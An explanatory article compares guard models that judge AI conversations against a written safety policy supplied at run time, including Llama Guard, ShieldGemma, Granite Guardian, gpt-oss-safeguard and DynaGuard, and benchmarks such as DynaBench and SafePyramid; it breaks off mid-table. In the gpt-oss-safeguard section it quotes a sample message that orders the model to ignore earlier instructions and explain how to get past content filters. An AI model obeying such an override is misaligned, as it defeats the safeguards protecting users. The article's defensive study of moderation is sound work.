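# Guard models that apply a written safety policy supplied at run time

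## What is a policy-adaptable guard, and how does it differ from one with a fixed list of harms?

A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model itself, that labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system as acceptable or not. It runs alongside the main model, which writes the replies to the user. A developer can run the guard on the user's message when it arrives and on the main model's reply before the user receives it. The application handles any flagged text, and may block it, send back a refusal or pass it to a human reviewer.

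Checking a user's message and checking an AI system's reply are separate tasks. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) observed in *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, that users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly provide them. On its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4, Meta tells developers to leave the reply out of the guard's prompt when they check the user's message. The prompt for checking a reply still includes the user's message, because a reply such as "yes, you can mix them" means little without the question.

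A guard enforces a safety policy, which is a written set of one or more rules about what content is allowed. A rule is a single requirement or prohibition. Many guards start from a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with definitions, such as hate speech or self-harm. Inan and colleagues separate the list of categories from the guidelines that define what is allowed within each one. This distinction matters because two companies can both have a category called "sexual content" but disagree about what belongs in it.

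Policies can also contain rules that no list of harms would include. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which became legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Whatever the rules are, the guard outputs a verdict of violation or no violation, sometimes with a list of the broken rules.

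Researchers often compare guards by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of violations that the guard catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages break the policy and a guard flags 60, of which 40 are real violations. Its precision is 40/60, or 0.67, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which here is 0.73. Flagging all 1,000 messages would give perfect recall but an F1 of only about 0.10. If half the messages were violations, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 score means little without knowing the share of violations in the test set.

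Many guards also produce a probability. Llama Guard uses the probability of the first word of its output, "safe" or "unsafe". The developer sets the threshold above which the guard flags content, and raising it usually increases precision but lowers recall. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. A perfect guard scores 1, and a guard that assigns probabilities at random scores about the same as the proportion of violations in the test set.

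### One message, two policies

Suppose a user writes: "How do I check my testicles for lumps, and what does a normal one feel like?"

The message goes to a medical forum whose policy allows users to name and describe any part of the body for health or education, and prohibits content written to arouse. The correct verdict is no violation. The same message also goes to a learning app for young children, whose policy prohibits any mention of genitals, even in a medical or educational context, and directs such questions to a parent. There the correct verdict is violation. Because the message is the same in both cases, a guard that judges only its text cannot get both verdicts right.

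A guard with one fixed set of definitions will misjudge content on either the forum or the app. The default definition of sexually explicit content in *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's guard, permits medical and scientific terms for human anatomy, which suits the forum but not the app. Meta's default list could be too strict for the forum. Its "Specialized Advice" category covers specialised medical advice, so a doctor's reply could count as a violation even though the forum exists to provide such replies.

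Hoover and colleagues wrote test cases of both sorts. In their "Ultra Safety" cases the policy prohibits language that ordinary harm taxonomies would allow, and in their "Anti Safety" cases it expressly allows something that other settings might treat as harmful, such as anatomy in a medical setting. The problem also arises outside text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a medical policy on nudity in images with a strict family policy, and *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the actions of AI agents.

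### Where the policy enters

To build a traditional classifier, annotators label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and the model trains on the labeled examples without being given the policy itself. According to OpenAI, the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Such classifiers can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining, and the forum and the learning app would each need their own classifier.

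A fixed-taxonomy guard such as Llama Guard has its harm categories in the prompt as text, but its maker trained it on one set of categories. A developer can edit the text, and how much this changes the guard's verdicts depends on how closely training tied them to the words in the prompt.

A policy-adaptable guard is meant to judge content by whatever policy the developer supplies with the request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy and a piece of content. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on 40,000 different policies, so it had no single list to memorise. With such a guard, the forum and the app could run the same model, each with its own written policy.

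Fixed-taxonomy and policy-adaptable guards differ in degree, and a policy slot is easy to add to a prompt. The original Llama Guard is a good example, because its developers tried to make the model's output depend on the policy in the prompt.

### How far Llama Guard follows its prompt

Inan and colleagues built their guard from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, using three quarters of the set for training. Meta's in-house red team, staff who normally probe models for weaknesses, labelled the set under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Each request to the guard contains the numbered categories with their descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI system, the conversation, and the output format. The guard should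 consider only the categories in that request.

Training on such prompts does not by itself produce that behaviour. If every training example carried the same six descriptions, the model could ignore them and lose nothing. So the team altered the examples in two ways:

- From some prompts they dropped a random number of categories that the example did not violate, and kept the label.
- From others they dropped every category that the example did violate, and changed the label to "safe".

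They also shuffled the category numbers, so that the model could not learn that, say, category 3 always means weapons.

The second alteration does the most to make the model use the supplied list. A request for help building a bomb should be labelled "unsafe" when the prompt includes the weapons category or any other category the request violates, and "safe" when all of those categories are removed. A model can fit both examples only by using the list. This is policy grounding, meaning that the verdict depends on the supplied rules and not just on associations learned in training.

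The alterations are also narrow, because they only turn six familiar categories on and off, without changing how a category is defined or adding a seventh. This suggests that the medical forum could delete an unwanted category with some confidence. The learning app needs a stricter definition than any the model has trained on, so it would be relying on whatever general ability to follow instructions the model kept from Llama 2.

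The adaptation experiment in *Llama Guard* (2023) tried to measure that ability using OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose 1,680 prompts are labeled under OpenAI's taxonomy rather than Meta's.

| System and prompt (December 2023) | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples each | 0.872 |
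| OpenAI's own moderation service | 0.856 |

The paper takes this as evidence that adaptation through the prompt works. But Llama Guard scored 0.837 with no information about OpenAI's policy, and supplying the new categories added 0.010. A guard that ignored those categories completely would therefore have scored 0.837, within 0.02 of the service that OpenAI had trained on data of the same kind. The first score was already close because both taxonomies cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and the score measures only whether a prompt violates any category. For example, a threat against a minority group is unsafe under either list.

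A gain this small could equally come from a guard that barely uses the policy text or from one that follows it faithfully, because a faithful guard's verdicts would not change where the two policies agree. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, since that would require many prompts on which Meta's policy and OpenAI's call for opposite verdicts.

The taxonomies differ in places. Llama Guard's had no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors, and it did not separate hate from hate that calls for violence. Scores for single categories were lower than the overall score, partly because scoring by category penalises a correct "unsafe" given under the wrong heading. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps and raised the overall score by 0.025, a larger gain than the category names brought. But examples show the guard how OpenAI's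 annotators label, which is a small amount of the same evidence a traditional classifier learns from, so this gain is weaker evidence that the guard can apply a rule from its wording.

Performance is much worse without that overlap. On DynaBench, a test set of custom policies that Hoover and colleagues published in 2025, the later Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 13.1%, compared with an average of 72.1% on six conventional safety benchmarks. The format may explain some of the drop, because the researchers had to put each policy into a single custom category called "Policy Violations". But the drop still suggests that Llama Guard 3 cannot follow just any written policy.

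Meta moved towards a common list of harms. Its *Llama Guard 2* page gives eleven training categories. Llama Guard 3 has fourteen: the thirteen hazards in a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, plus abuse of code interpreters. Llama Guard 4 keeps the same scheme, according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card explains that every guard does best on test data that match its own policy, which makes guards difficult to compare, and Meta hoped that a shared standard would help. In every version, developers can still edit the prompt template to rewrite the category descriptions or add their own categories.

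### Which guards count as adaptable?

Researchers disagree about which guards count as policy-adaptable. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guards that work from supplied policies, places the Llama Guard series, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian among the guards with predefined taxonomies. The guards it lists as policy-configurable include gpt-oss-safeguard, DynaGuard, FlexGuard and an early example, ShieldLM.

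ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian could also be considered policy-adaptable, because both take a definition of the violation in the prompt. Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma lists "a set of policies" as part of the input and says that the answer states whether the text violates them. IBM advertises built-in criteria for Granite Guardian and also invites users to "bring their own criteria". Google's team used ShieldGemma as an adaptable guard when evaluating it on OpenAI's moderation dataset. ShieldGemma's taxonomy has no separate self-harm category, so the team substituted OpenAI's definitions, and in July 2024 it reported AUPRCs of 0.886 to 0.907 for the three model sizes. As with Llama Guard, the overlap between the taxonomies makes these results weaker evidence of adaptability.

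The makers describe the guard's interface, which accepts new policy text, while Zhang and colleagues go by its training, which for ShieldGemma covered six harm types. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group on a policy-adaptable guard for text and images, gives the best reason to side with Zhang and colleagues: a guard trained on fixed labels often learns to match surface patterns to those labels, and putting a new policy in its prompt may not change its judgments. But training is an imperfect guide too. Llama Guard's altered examples did vary the policy, though only by deleting parts of it, and a guard trained on thousands of policies may still fail on the next one. Zhang and colleagues call the approach "under-defined" because guards that accept a user's policy differ in how they handle it and in what they output.

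### A working test

A guard's behaviour is a better criterion for whether it is policy-adaptable than its interface or training recipe. The test is to keep the content fixed, change only the policy, and check whether the verdict changes when, and only when, the new policy requires it. If the learning app adds a rule about refunds, the verdict on the anatomy question should stay the same. A guard that changes its verdict at every edit follows the policy no better than one that never changes it.

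The policy edits in this test also vary in difficulty. Deleting a rule is the easiest, and the one that Llama Guard's training covered. Adding an exemption for medical contexts or widening the definition of sexual content is harder, and adding a rule on a subject outside every safety taxonomy is harder still. A guard can pass at one level and fail at the next, so stating which edits it handles is more informative than calling it "adaptable".

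Song and colleagues developed a score to measure this for images. They judged each of 265 images under an average of seven or eight policies, so that nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and not under others. Their Policy Shift Score pairs cases that share an image and a type of risk but have opposite correct verdicts, and a guard earns credit only if it gets both right. A guard that ignored the policy would be right on half of these cases but score zero on the pairs. Guessing at random on each case would score about 25 out of 100.

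In July 2026 Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.6 out of 100. This is far below what coin-tossing would score, so its verdict hardly ever changed in the right direction when the policy changed. Meta says the model is not designed to classify images on their own, so the score may understate how well it handles text. That caveat applies less to GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard for images and text, which scored 3.2. Its F1 on the same cases was 59.2, lower than it would have been if the model had flagged everything, since about half the cases are violations. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a guard, scored 45.5, and the 7-billion-parameter guard that Song and colleagues trained on matched pairs of this kind scored 72.1.

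## How do these guards read a policy and reach a verdict?

Song and colleagues tested image guards and found that a policy in the prompt can make almost no difference to the verdict. The policy's effect depends on how much of it fits into one request, what the developer trained the model on, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Google, IBM, OpenAI and the team behind DynaGuard made quite different choices on these points.

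### ShieldGemma: a score for one rule at a time

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All three are versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, trained further on moderation examples.

According to the model card for *ShieldGemma*, a request opens with a line telling the model that it is a policy expert. The request then gives the user's message, the AI system's reply if there is one to check, the safety guideline, and a closing question about whether the text violates the guideline. Google's sample prompt contains a single principle, "No Hate Speech", with a one-sentence definition. To check a message against six rules this way, a developer runs the guard six times. To get one overall verdict in its tests, Google's team took the highest of the separate scores.

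The closing question tells the model to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then to work through the case step by step. Any explanation therefore comes too late to affect the answer. Google advises developers to skip it and use only the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its first token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The *ShieldGemma* paper turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

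score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL(Yes) and LL(No) are the log likelihoods of "Yes" and "No", meaning the natural logarithms of their probabilities. The function exp reverses the logarithm. T is a temperature, which makes the score more or less extreme, and α is a constant that allows for uncertainty.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other tokens. At T = 1 the exponentials are 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 with α = 0 and 0.7/1.0 = 0.70 with α = 0.1.

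So α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when both probabilities are small. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.006 and "No" had 0.002, the score would still be 0.75 with α = 0 but only 0.51 with α = 0.1, which seems right for a model that has hardly answered the question. Raising T also moves the score towards 0.5. In the first example, with α = 0, the score is 0.90 at T = 0.5 and 0.63 at T = 2. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 for its published results.

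A score lets the developer adjust the threshold for blocking. The children's learning app could block everything that scores above 0.3, while the medical forum could block only what scores above 0.9, and either could send the middle range to a human moderator. The guard runs separately for each rule, so each rule can have its own threshold. Google recommends adjusting the thresholds because ShieldGemma can be too conservative when it filters replies.

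Adjusting a threshold is an imprecise way to change a policy, though. If the forum raises the threshold for sexual content, more borderline text of every kind gets through, not just the anatomy questions. Choosing a good threshold also requires labelled examples from the developer's own users, and collecting those is part of the work that a written policy is supposed to save.

ShieldGemma's training data limit how far it can adapt. Google had language models write about 120,000 user messages and replies, aimed at hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment, and added 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset. It then selected 15,000 of these, favouring cases where an earlier Gemma model's predictions were uncertain, and had three people rate each one. It used 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing. The labels cover the four targeted harms plus violence and obscenity,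 but the last two are rare. The test set includes only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity.

Each harm type came with its own definition. The model had to distinguish between these definitions, because the same threat can count as harassment and not as sexual content, but it did not have to track the details within each one. Nothing in the paper suggests, for instance, that the team removed the exemption for medical terms from its definition of sexually explicit content and relabelled the examples to match. The learning app's developer can delete that exemption from the prompt, but ShieldGemma was not trained to change its answer in response.

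Google warns in its model card that the model is "highly sensitive" to how a developer words the principles and may behave unpredictably where the language is ambiguous or nuanced. Being sensitive to the wording is different from following it, since rephrasing a principle without changing its meaning could move the score as much as changing the rule.

### Granite Guardian: from detecting risks to checking any criterion

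IBM's Granite Guardian began as a detector of listed risks and has become a more general judge. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* describes a model that detects risks in prompts and responses. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the model card for the version released in April 2026, describes a model that judges whether text meets "specified criteria", which the user can write.

The built-in criteria include harm, social bias, violence, profanity and jailbreaking (attempts to get round an AI system's safeguards). Others have little to do with harm, such as groundedness (whether the documents the system retrieved support its reply) and faulty calls to software tools.

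A request to version 4.1 consists of the conversation followed by a block of instructions. The block tells the model whether to reason first, gives the criterion, and ends with a fixed instruction to return "yes" if the text meets the criterion and "no" otherwise. A developer's own criterion goes in the same place as a built-in one. In IBM's examples for version 3.3, the developer instead selects a built-in criterion by a short name, such as "jailbreak", and passes custom text in a separate field.

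The meaning of "yes" depends on how the developer phrases the criterion. In one of IBM Research's examples, the criterion is that a message contains personal information, so "yes" signals a problem. In another, it is that every line of a poem starts with a capital letter, so "yes" means the poem passes. A developer who mixes prohibitions with requirements has to keep track of what "yes" means for each criterion, or the application will block replies that comply.

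In its reasoning mode, the model writes an analysis before giving the score, and in the other mode it gives the score immediately. IBM Research suggests the reasoning mode when people want a justification and the other mode when speed matters.

The main change in version 4.1 is its handling of custom criteria. IBM Research measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on texts that meet the criterion and on texts that do not, so guessing scores 0.5.

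| Model (results from April 2026) | IFEval multi-constraint | InfoBench, human labels | InfoBench, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3, with reasoning | 0.404 | 0.366 | 0.358 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, without reasoning | 0.458 | 0.535 | 0.585 |
| Granite 4.1, no guard training | 0.569 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, with reasoning | 0.827 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, without reasoning | 0.844 | 0.706 | 0.726 |

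The headline gain, from 0.458 to 0.844, starts from a score worse than guessing. Version 3.3 may have treated "yes" as a sign of risk. In IBM's documentation, its reasoning on a custom criterion ends with a score of yes because "there is a risk associated". This would tend to reverse its answers whenever "yes" meant that a reply had done what it should. A fairer baseline is the ordinary Granite 4.1 model, which scored 0.569 with prompting alone, so guard training added about 0.28.

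These tests also measure instruction following, not safety judgement. IFEval's constraints include putting the whole reply in quotation marks or ending it with a particular word. InfoBench breaks an instruction into small questions, such as whether the places in a list are in the United States. A guard that can check such things has learned to apply a given criterion, which is part of following a policy. But the medical forum needs a guard that can judge whether a passage describes the body to inform or to arouse, and skill at checking quotation marks is weak evidence of that ability. The new version did no better on IBM Research's safety benchmarks, where its overall F1 without reasoning was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for version 3.3.

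Reasoning did not help with custom criteria either. Version 4.1 scored slightly higher without it on all three tests.

IBM's training data combine human and synthetic examples. IBM took samples from Anthropic's public dataset, had Granite and Mixtral models write responses, and paid annotators at DataForce to label the results under different safety criteria. It then added synthetic examples for hallucination and jailbreaking. IBM Research does not describe any training data for custom criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how varied they were or how closely they resembled the test questions. IBM tells users to test their own criteria before relying on them.

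### gpt-oss-safeguard: a whole policy, with reasoning

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. Both are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open language models. They take the policy and the content as separate inputs and write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a verdict. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

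A code sample from Triton AI, a model service at the University of California San Diego, puts the policy in the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions. The content to classify goes in the user message. The sample policy prohibits requests for passwords or secret keys, and the content is a request for one.

Keeping the policy separate from the content is useful because the content may contain instructions. In an example from *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a guide to the model by the hosting company Groq, the content is an order to ignore all earlier instructions and explain how to get past content filters. The guard should label this text, not obey it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the company trained the models on conflicts between messages so that system messages take priority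 over user messages.

The policy also sets the form of the verdict. In Triton AI's sample policy, the verdict is a 1 or 0 with the category of violation, and Groq's sample adds a short rationale. Neither format includes a probability. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, which lists OpenAI's prompting guide among its sources, notes that such binary decisions are harder to calibrate than a traditional classifier's scores. A developer can make ShieldGemma stricter by lowering a threshold, but the usual way to make gpt-oss-safeguard stricter is to rewrite the rule.

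#### How OpenAI trained the internal version

OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open implementation of an approach it first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It trained Safety Reasoner on policy labelling tasks by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI rewarded answers that matched correct judgements by human experts, and believes this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a verdict.

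Unlike a traditional classifier, Safety Reasoner was given the policy as part of the problem during training, so it could earn reward by using the policy. Whether it needed the policy depends on the training cases. If nearly all the policies defined hate speech similarly, a model could earn most of the reward by relying on a general sense of what hate speech is. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used or how much they differed.

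According to its technical report, OpenAI trained the open models to reason from a supplied policy. The report does not describe the data or the reward, so these models may not have had the same training.

According to the report, OpenAI did not train directly on the content of the chain of thought, partly to keep it useful for understanding how the models classify. The reasoning can therefore include invented material, even rules that are not in the policy. A developer can use it to look for the policy sentence that caused a wrong verdict, but should check that the sentence is in the policy.

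#### Writing a policy for it

The tutorial recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and examples. A template from LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), published by a company whose software runs the models on a user's own computer, has much the same layout. For OpenAI's example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, a short policy could look like this:

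```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the post breaks the cheating policy.
Answer 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

DEFINITIONS
Cheat: software or a bug that gives a player an unfair
advantage in an online match.
Cheat code: a code that the game's makers put in the
single-player mode. A cheat code is not a cheat.

VIOLATES (1)
- Offers, sells or links to a cheat
- Asks or explains how to use a cheat or avoid a ban for it

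DOES NOT VIOLATE (0)
- Shares a cheat code
- Complains about cheats or reports a player for using one

EXAMPLES
"Selling an aimbot, works on the new patch" = 1
"Whoever came first was clearly using an aimbot" = 0
"How do I get round an aimbot ban?" = 1
"Type MOONJUMP in the menu for low gravity" = 0
```

The examples cover the boundary cases. "Aimbot", a program that aims for the player, appears under both labels, and the last post is allowed only because of the definition of a cheat code. The tutorial advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the guard to decide when the rule applies. It also suggests a third outcome, referral to a person, for cases that the policy cannot settle. It gives the best policy length as 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing, though the models can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens.

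Even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). In March 2026 the company therefore published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models, on subjects including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI calls them a starting point and expects developers to adapt them. Developers still have to decide what their policy prohibits, and any vague wording in it becomes part of the guard's prompt.

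### DynaGuard: training on thousands of policies

Researchers at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One released DynaGuard in September 2025. The guard takes a list of rules and a conversation, possibly with many turns, and judges whether the AI system broke any of the rules. ShieldLM had already accepted rules from its users, but DynaGuard stands out for the variety of its training policies and how fully the team describes them.

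Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, on subjects from tone of voice to financial regulation, and used three commercial language models to expand them to 5,000. Some rules prohibit an action, such as giving discounts, and others require one, such as calling the sales department if a customer has a budget over $90,000. The team combined the rules into policies, most with a few rules but some with dozens, and had a language model reword the policies until there were 40,000 different ones.

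For each policy, language models then wrote a conversation between a fictional customer and a fictional company's assistant. Hoover and colleagues wanted cases that were hard even for the best models available to them, which made labelling difficult. They therefore had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time, which is much easier than judging it against all of them. If the assistant broke any rule, the case counted as a violation. DynaGuard has to reach the same answer when given the entire policy at once. Hoover and colleagues split each policy into single rules only once, to make the training labels, whereas a developer using ShieldGemma does so at every request.

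The labels appear to be fairly reliable. Three people checked 743 of the harder training cases and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

DynaGuard's training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce correct outputs. Given rules r and a conversation x, training adjusted the model's parameters to reduce −log P(y | r, x), where P(y | r, x) is the probability the model gives to the correct verdict y. This loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For a third of the examples, the target also included a reasoning text t before the verdict, so training reduced −log P(t, y | r, x) instead. Training on both kinds of examples gave DynaGuard a fast mode and a reasoning mode. Half of the 80,000 examples came from the new policies and half from four existing safety datasets, which the team had recast as rules.

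Reinforcement learning followed, on 11,000 examples, by a method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same case, and each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a case, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and six are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the reasoning and verdicts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case, so it learns mostly from cases where its verdicts are inconsistent.

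A general sense of harm is little help with rules like these. Offering a discount isn't dangerous, so the verdict depends on whether this company's policy forbids it. The model therefore has much more reason to use the policy text than it would with six familiar harm categories. However, Hoover and colleagues generated each conversation to suit its policy, and they do not describe pairing one conversation with two policies that call for opposite verdicts, as Song and colleagues did for images. A model could sometimes pick up clues to the verdict from the conversation alone, for example when a customer pushes hard for something and the assistant gives in.

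The developer chooses a mode by starting the model's output with a tag that calls for either an answer or reasoning. The reasoning mode raised the average F1 of the 8-billion-parameter version by only 1.3 points. In fast mode, the developer can also request a short explanation after the verdict, which the main model can use to rewrite a rejected reply. Hoover and colleagues tested this with Ministral-8B, a small general-purpose model, on the IFEval instructions. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8% when DynaGuard checked its replies and explained the violations. It did not improve when Llama Guard 3 or either of two other guards replaced DynaGuard.

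## How well do they apply rules they have not seen?

A guard model can do well on familiar harms without relying on the policy in its prompt, so researchers have to test it on rules that its training did not cover. Scores on such tests range from over 90% to under 10%, depending on how unfamiliar the rules are and how many the guard must apply at once.

### Older tests cover familiar harms

Google and OpenAI both reported results on two public test sets, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat. Meta had already tested Llama Guard on the OpenAI set. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 messages that users sent to an open-source chatbot, each labeled toxic or not toxic.

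| Model | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (July 2024) | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| ShieldGemma 27B (July 2024) | 80.5% | 72.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (October 2025) | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (October 2025) | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no guard training (October 2025) | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Google's and OpenAI's scores are not directly comparable. The *ShieldGemma* paper reports "optimal" F1, meaning F1 at the threshold that gives the highest score on the test set. For the 2022 set, Google's team also put the dataset's original definitions in the prompt, while OpenAI used its own current policies and adapted one of them.

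On ToxicChat, neither guard received the policy behind the labels. Google's team used ShieldGemma's own six harm types, and OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on its internal policies. The results therefore measure how closely each guard's toxicity judgments match the annotators', and are weak evidence of how well it follows a written rule.

In *CoPE*, a paper on a small policy-adaptable guard, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out that most public benchmarks do not disclose the guidelines their annotators followed, or have guidelines as brief as "label hate speech". They built their own test from policies and texts kept out of training. CoPE and ShieldGemma 9B both started from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but CoPE trained on texts whose correct label changes from one policy to another. On Ethos, a public hate speech benchmark, CoPE's F1 was 84% and ShieldGemma's was 82%.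 On the unseen policies, CoPE scored 91% to ShieldGemma's 80% for hate speech, and 73% to 52% for harassment. CoPE had an advantage on these policies because they came from the same process as its training policies, but on a public benchmark alone the two guards would have looked almost equally good.

### Several policies at once

In October 2025 OpenAI published results from an internal test in which a model receives several policies at once. A case counts as correct only if the model's verdict is right under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of cases right and the 20b version got 43.6%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2%, its general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking got 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, which has no guard training, got 32.5%.

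Exact match requires the guard to be right on every policy, so errors compound and these figures look poor beside an F1 of 82.9%. A guard that judges seven policies with 90% accuracy on each, and makes its errors independently, would get all seven right in about 48% of cases (0.9⁷). Seven is only an illustration, because OpenAI does not give the number of policies. A score of 46.3% would mean 68% accuracy on each policy if there were two, and 93% if there were ten.

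Guard training added 13.8 points to the larger gpt-oss model's score on this test but only 2.5 points on the 2022 set, so the older set failed to measure most of the improvement. But OpenAI does not say whether the models had already seen the policies in this test during training. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy.

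### DynaBench: rules absent from training

Hoover and colleagues kept the rules in their DynaBench test set separate from those in DynaGuard's training data. For each of the 543 test dialogues, a person described what happens and how the assistant follows or breaks the policy, and a language model helped write the conversation. The median policy has ten rules and the longest has 91.

| Model (September 2025) | F1 on DynaBench |
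|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard-8B started from | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% |

ShieldGemma, like Llama Guard 3, does worse here than on familiar harms. DynaGuard's F1 is only slightly higher than the 66% or so that a guard would get by flagging everything, since 267 of the 543 dialogues contain a violation. Precision and recall are more informative. When Feng and colleagues ran DynaGuard-8B on the same dialogues in September 2026, 88% of its flags were correct (precision) and it caught 69% of the violations (recall), for an F1 of 77.3%. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 81.3%.

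Hoover and colleagues also ran a training experiment that is more informative about unseen rules than the ranking. Each time they trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, they used the same procedure and number of examples and changed only the source of the data.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | F1 on WildGuard, a conventional safety test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
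| Safety datasets only | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Varied policies only | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |

Training on safety data nearly doubled the model's score on familiar harms but barely improved its handling of custom rules. Training on varied policies raised both scores, even though those policies contained no safety categories. So practice on many different rules seems to teach a skill that transfers to new ones. It is less clear how well the skill transfers, because the training and test sets share an author and a format, and *LPG* (2026), a paper on a rival guard, warns that DynaGuard is probably overfitted to DynaBench's wording.

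Zhang and colleagues object that many DynaBench rules resemble "Never use emojis", which makes the test closer to ordinary instruction following than to safety work. The objection is fair for much of the set, but the "Ultra Safety" and "Anti Safety" cases do test safety judgement. The overall F1 combines these cases with rules about counting words and thanking customers.

### SafePyramid: rules that affect each other

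Zhang and colleagues released the SafePyramid benchmark in June 2026. It has 1,000 conversations on subjects such as fraud, privacy and sexual content, and each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty.

The first policy consists of separate rules. In one conversation, a startup founder asks a chatbot how to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. The policy has 17 rules, and the chatbot breaks six of them. Others are distractors, which are rules on the same subject that the chatbot does not break. One prohibits instructions for scraping voice recordings from public websites.

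The second policy adds exceptions and conditions. In another conversation, a user's urgent deadline triggers an exception that waives one rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. A guard that checks each rule separately will get such cases wrong. The third policy keeps this structure but rewrites it using an invented framework whose concepts the policy defines, so the guard cannot rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud.

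The guard has to list every broken rule. Zhang and colleagues score the list by a rule matching rate. For each case they count the missed rules and the false flags and take the larger number. The case passes at a threshold τ if

max(false flags, missed rules) ≤ (1 − τ) × number of broken rules

They test each case at τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and average the four results. The last threshold requires an exact match.

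If a guard in the voice recording case finds five of the six broken rules and wrongly flags the rule about scraping, it has one missed rule and one false flag, so the larger number is 1. The four thresholds allow 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 errors, so the guard passes the first two and scores 50%. A guard that found only four of the six would score zero. DynaBench would count both answers as correct, because it checks only whether the guard can tell if the assistant broke any rule.

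| Rule matching rate (June 2026) | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented frameworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
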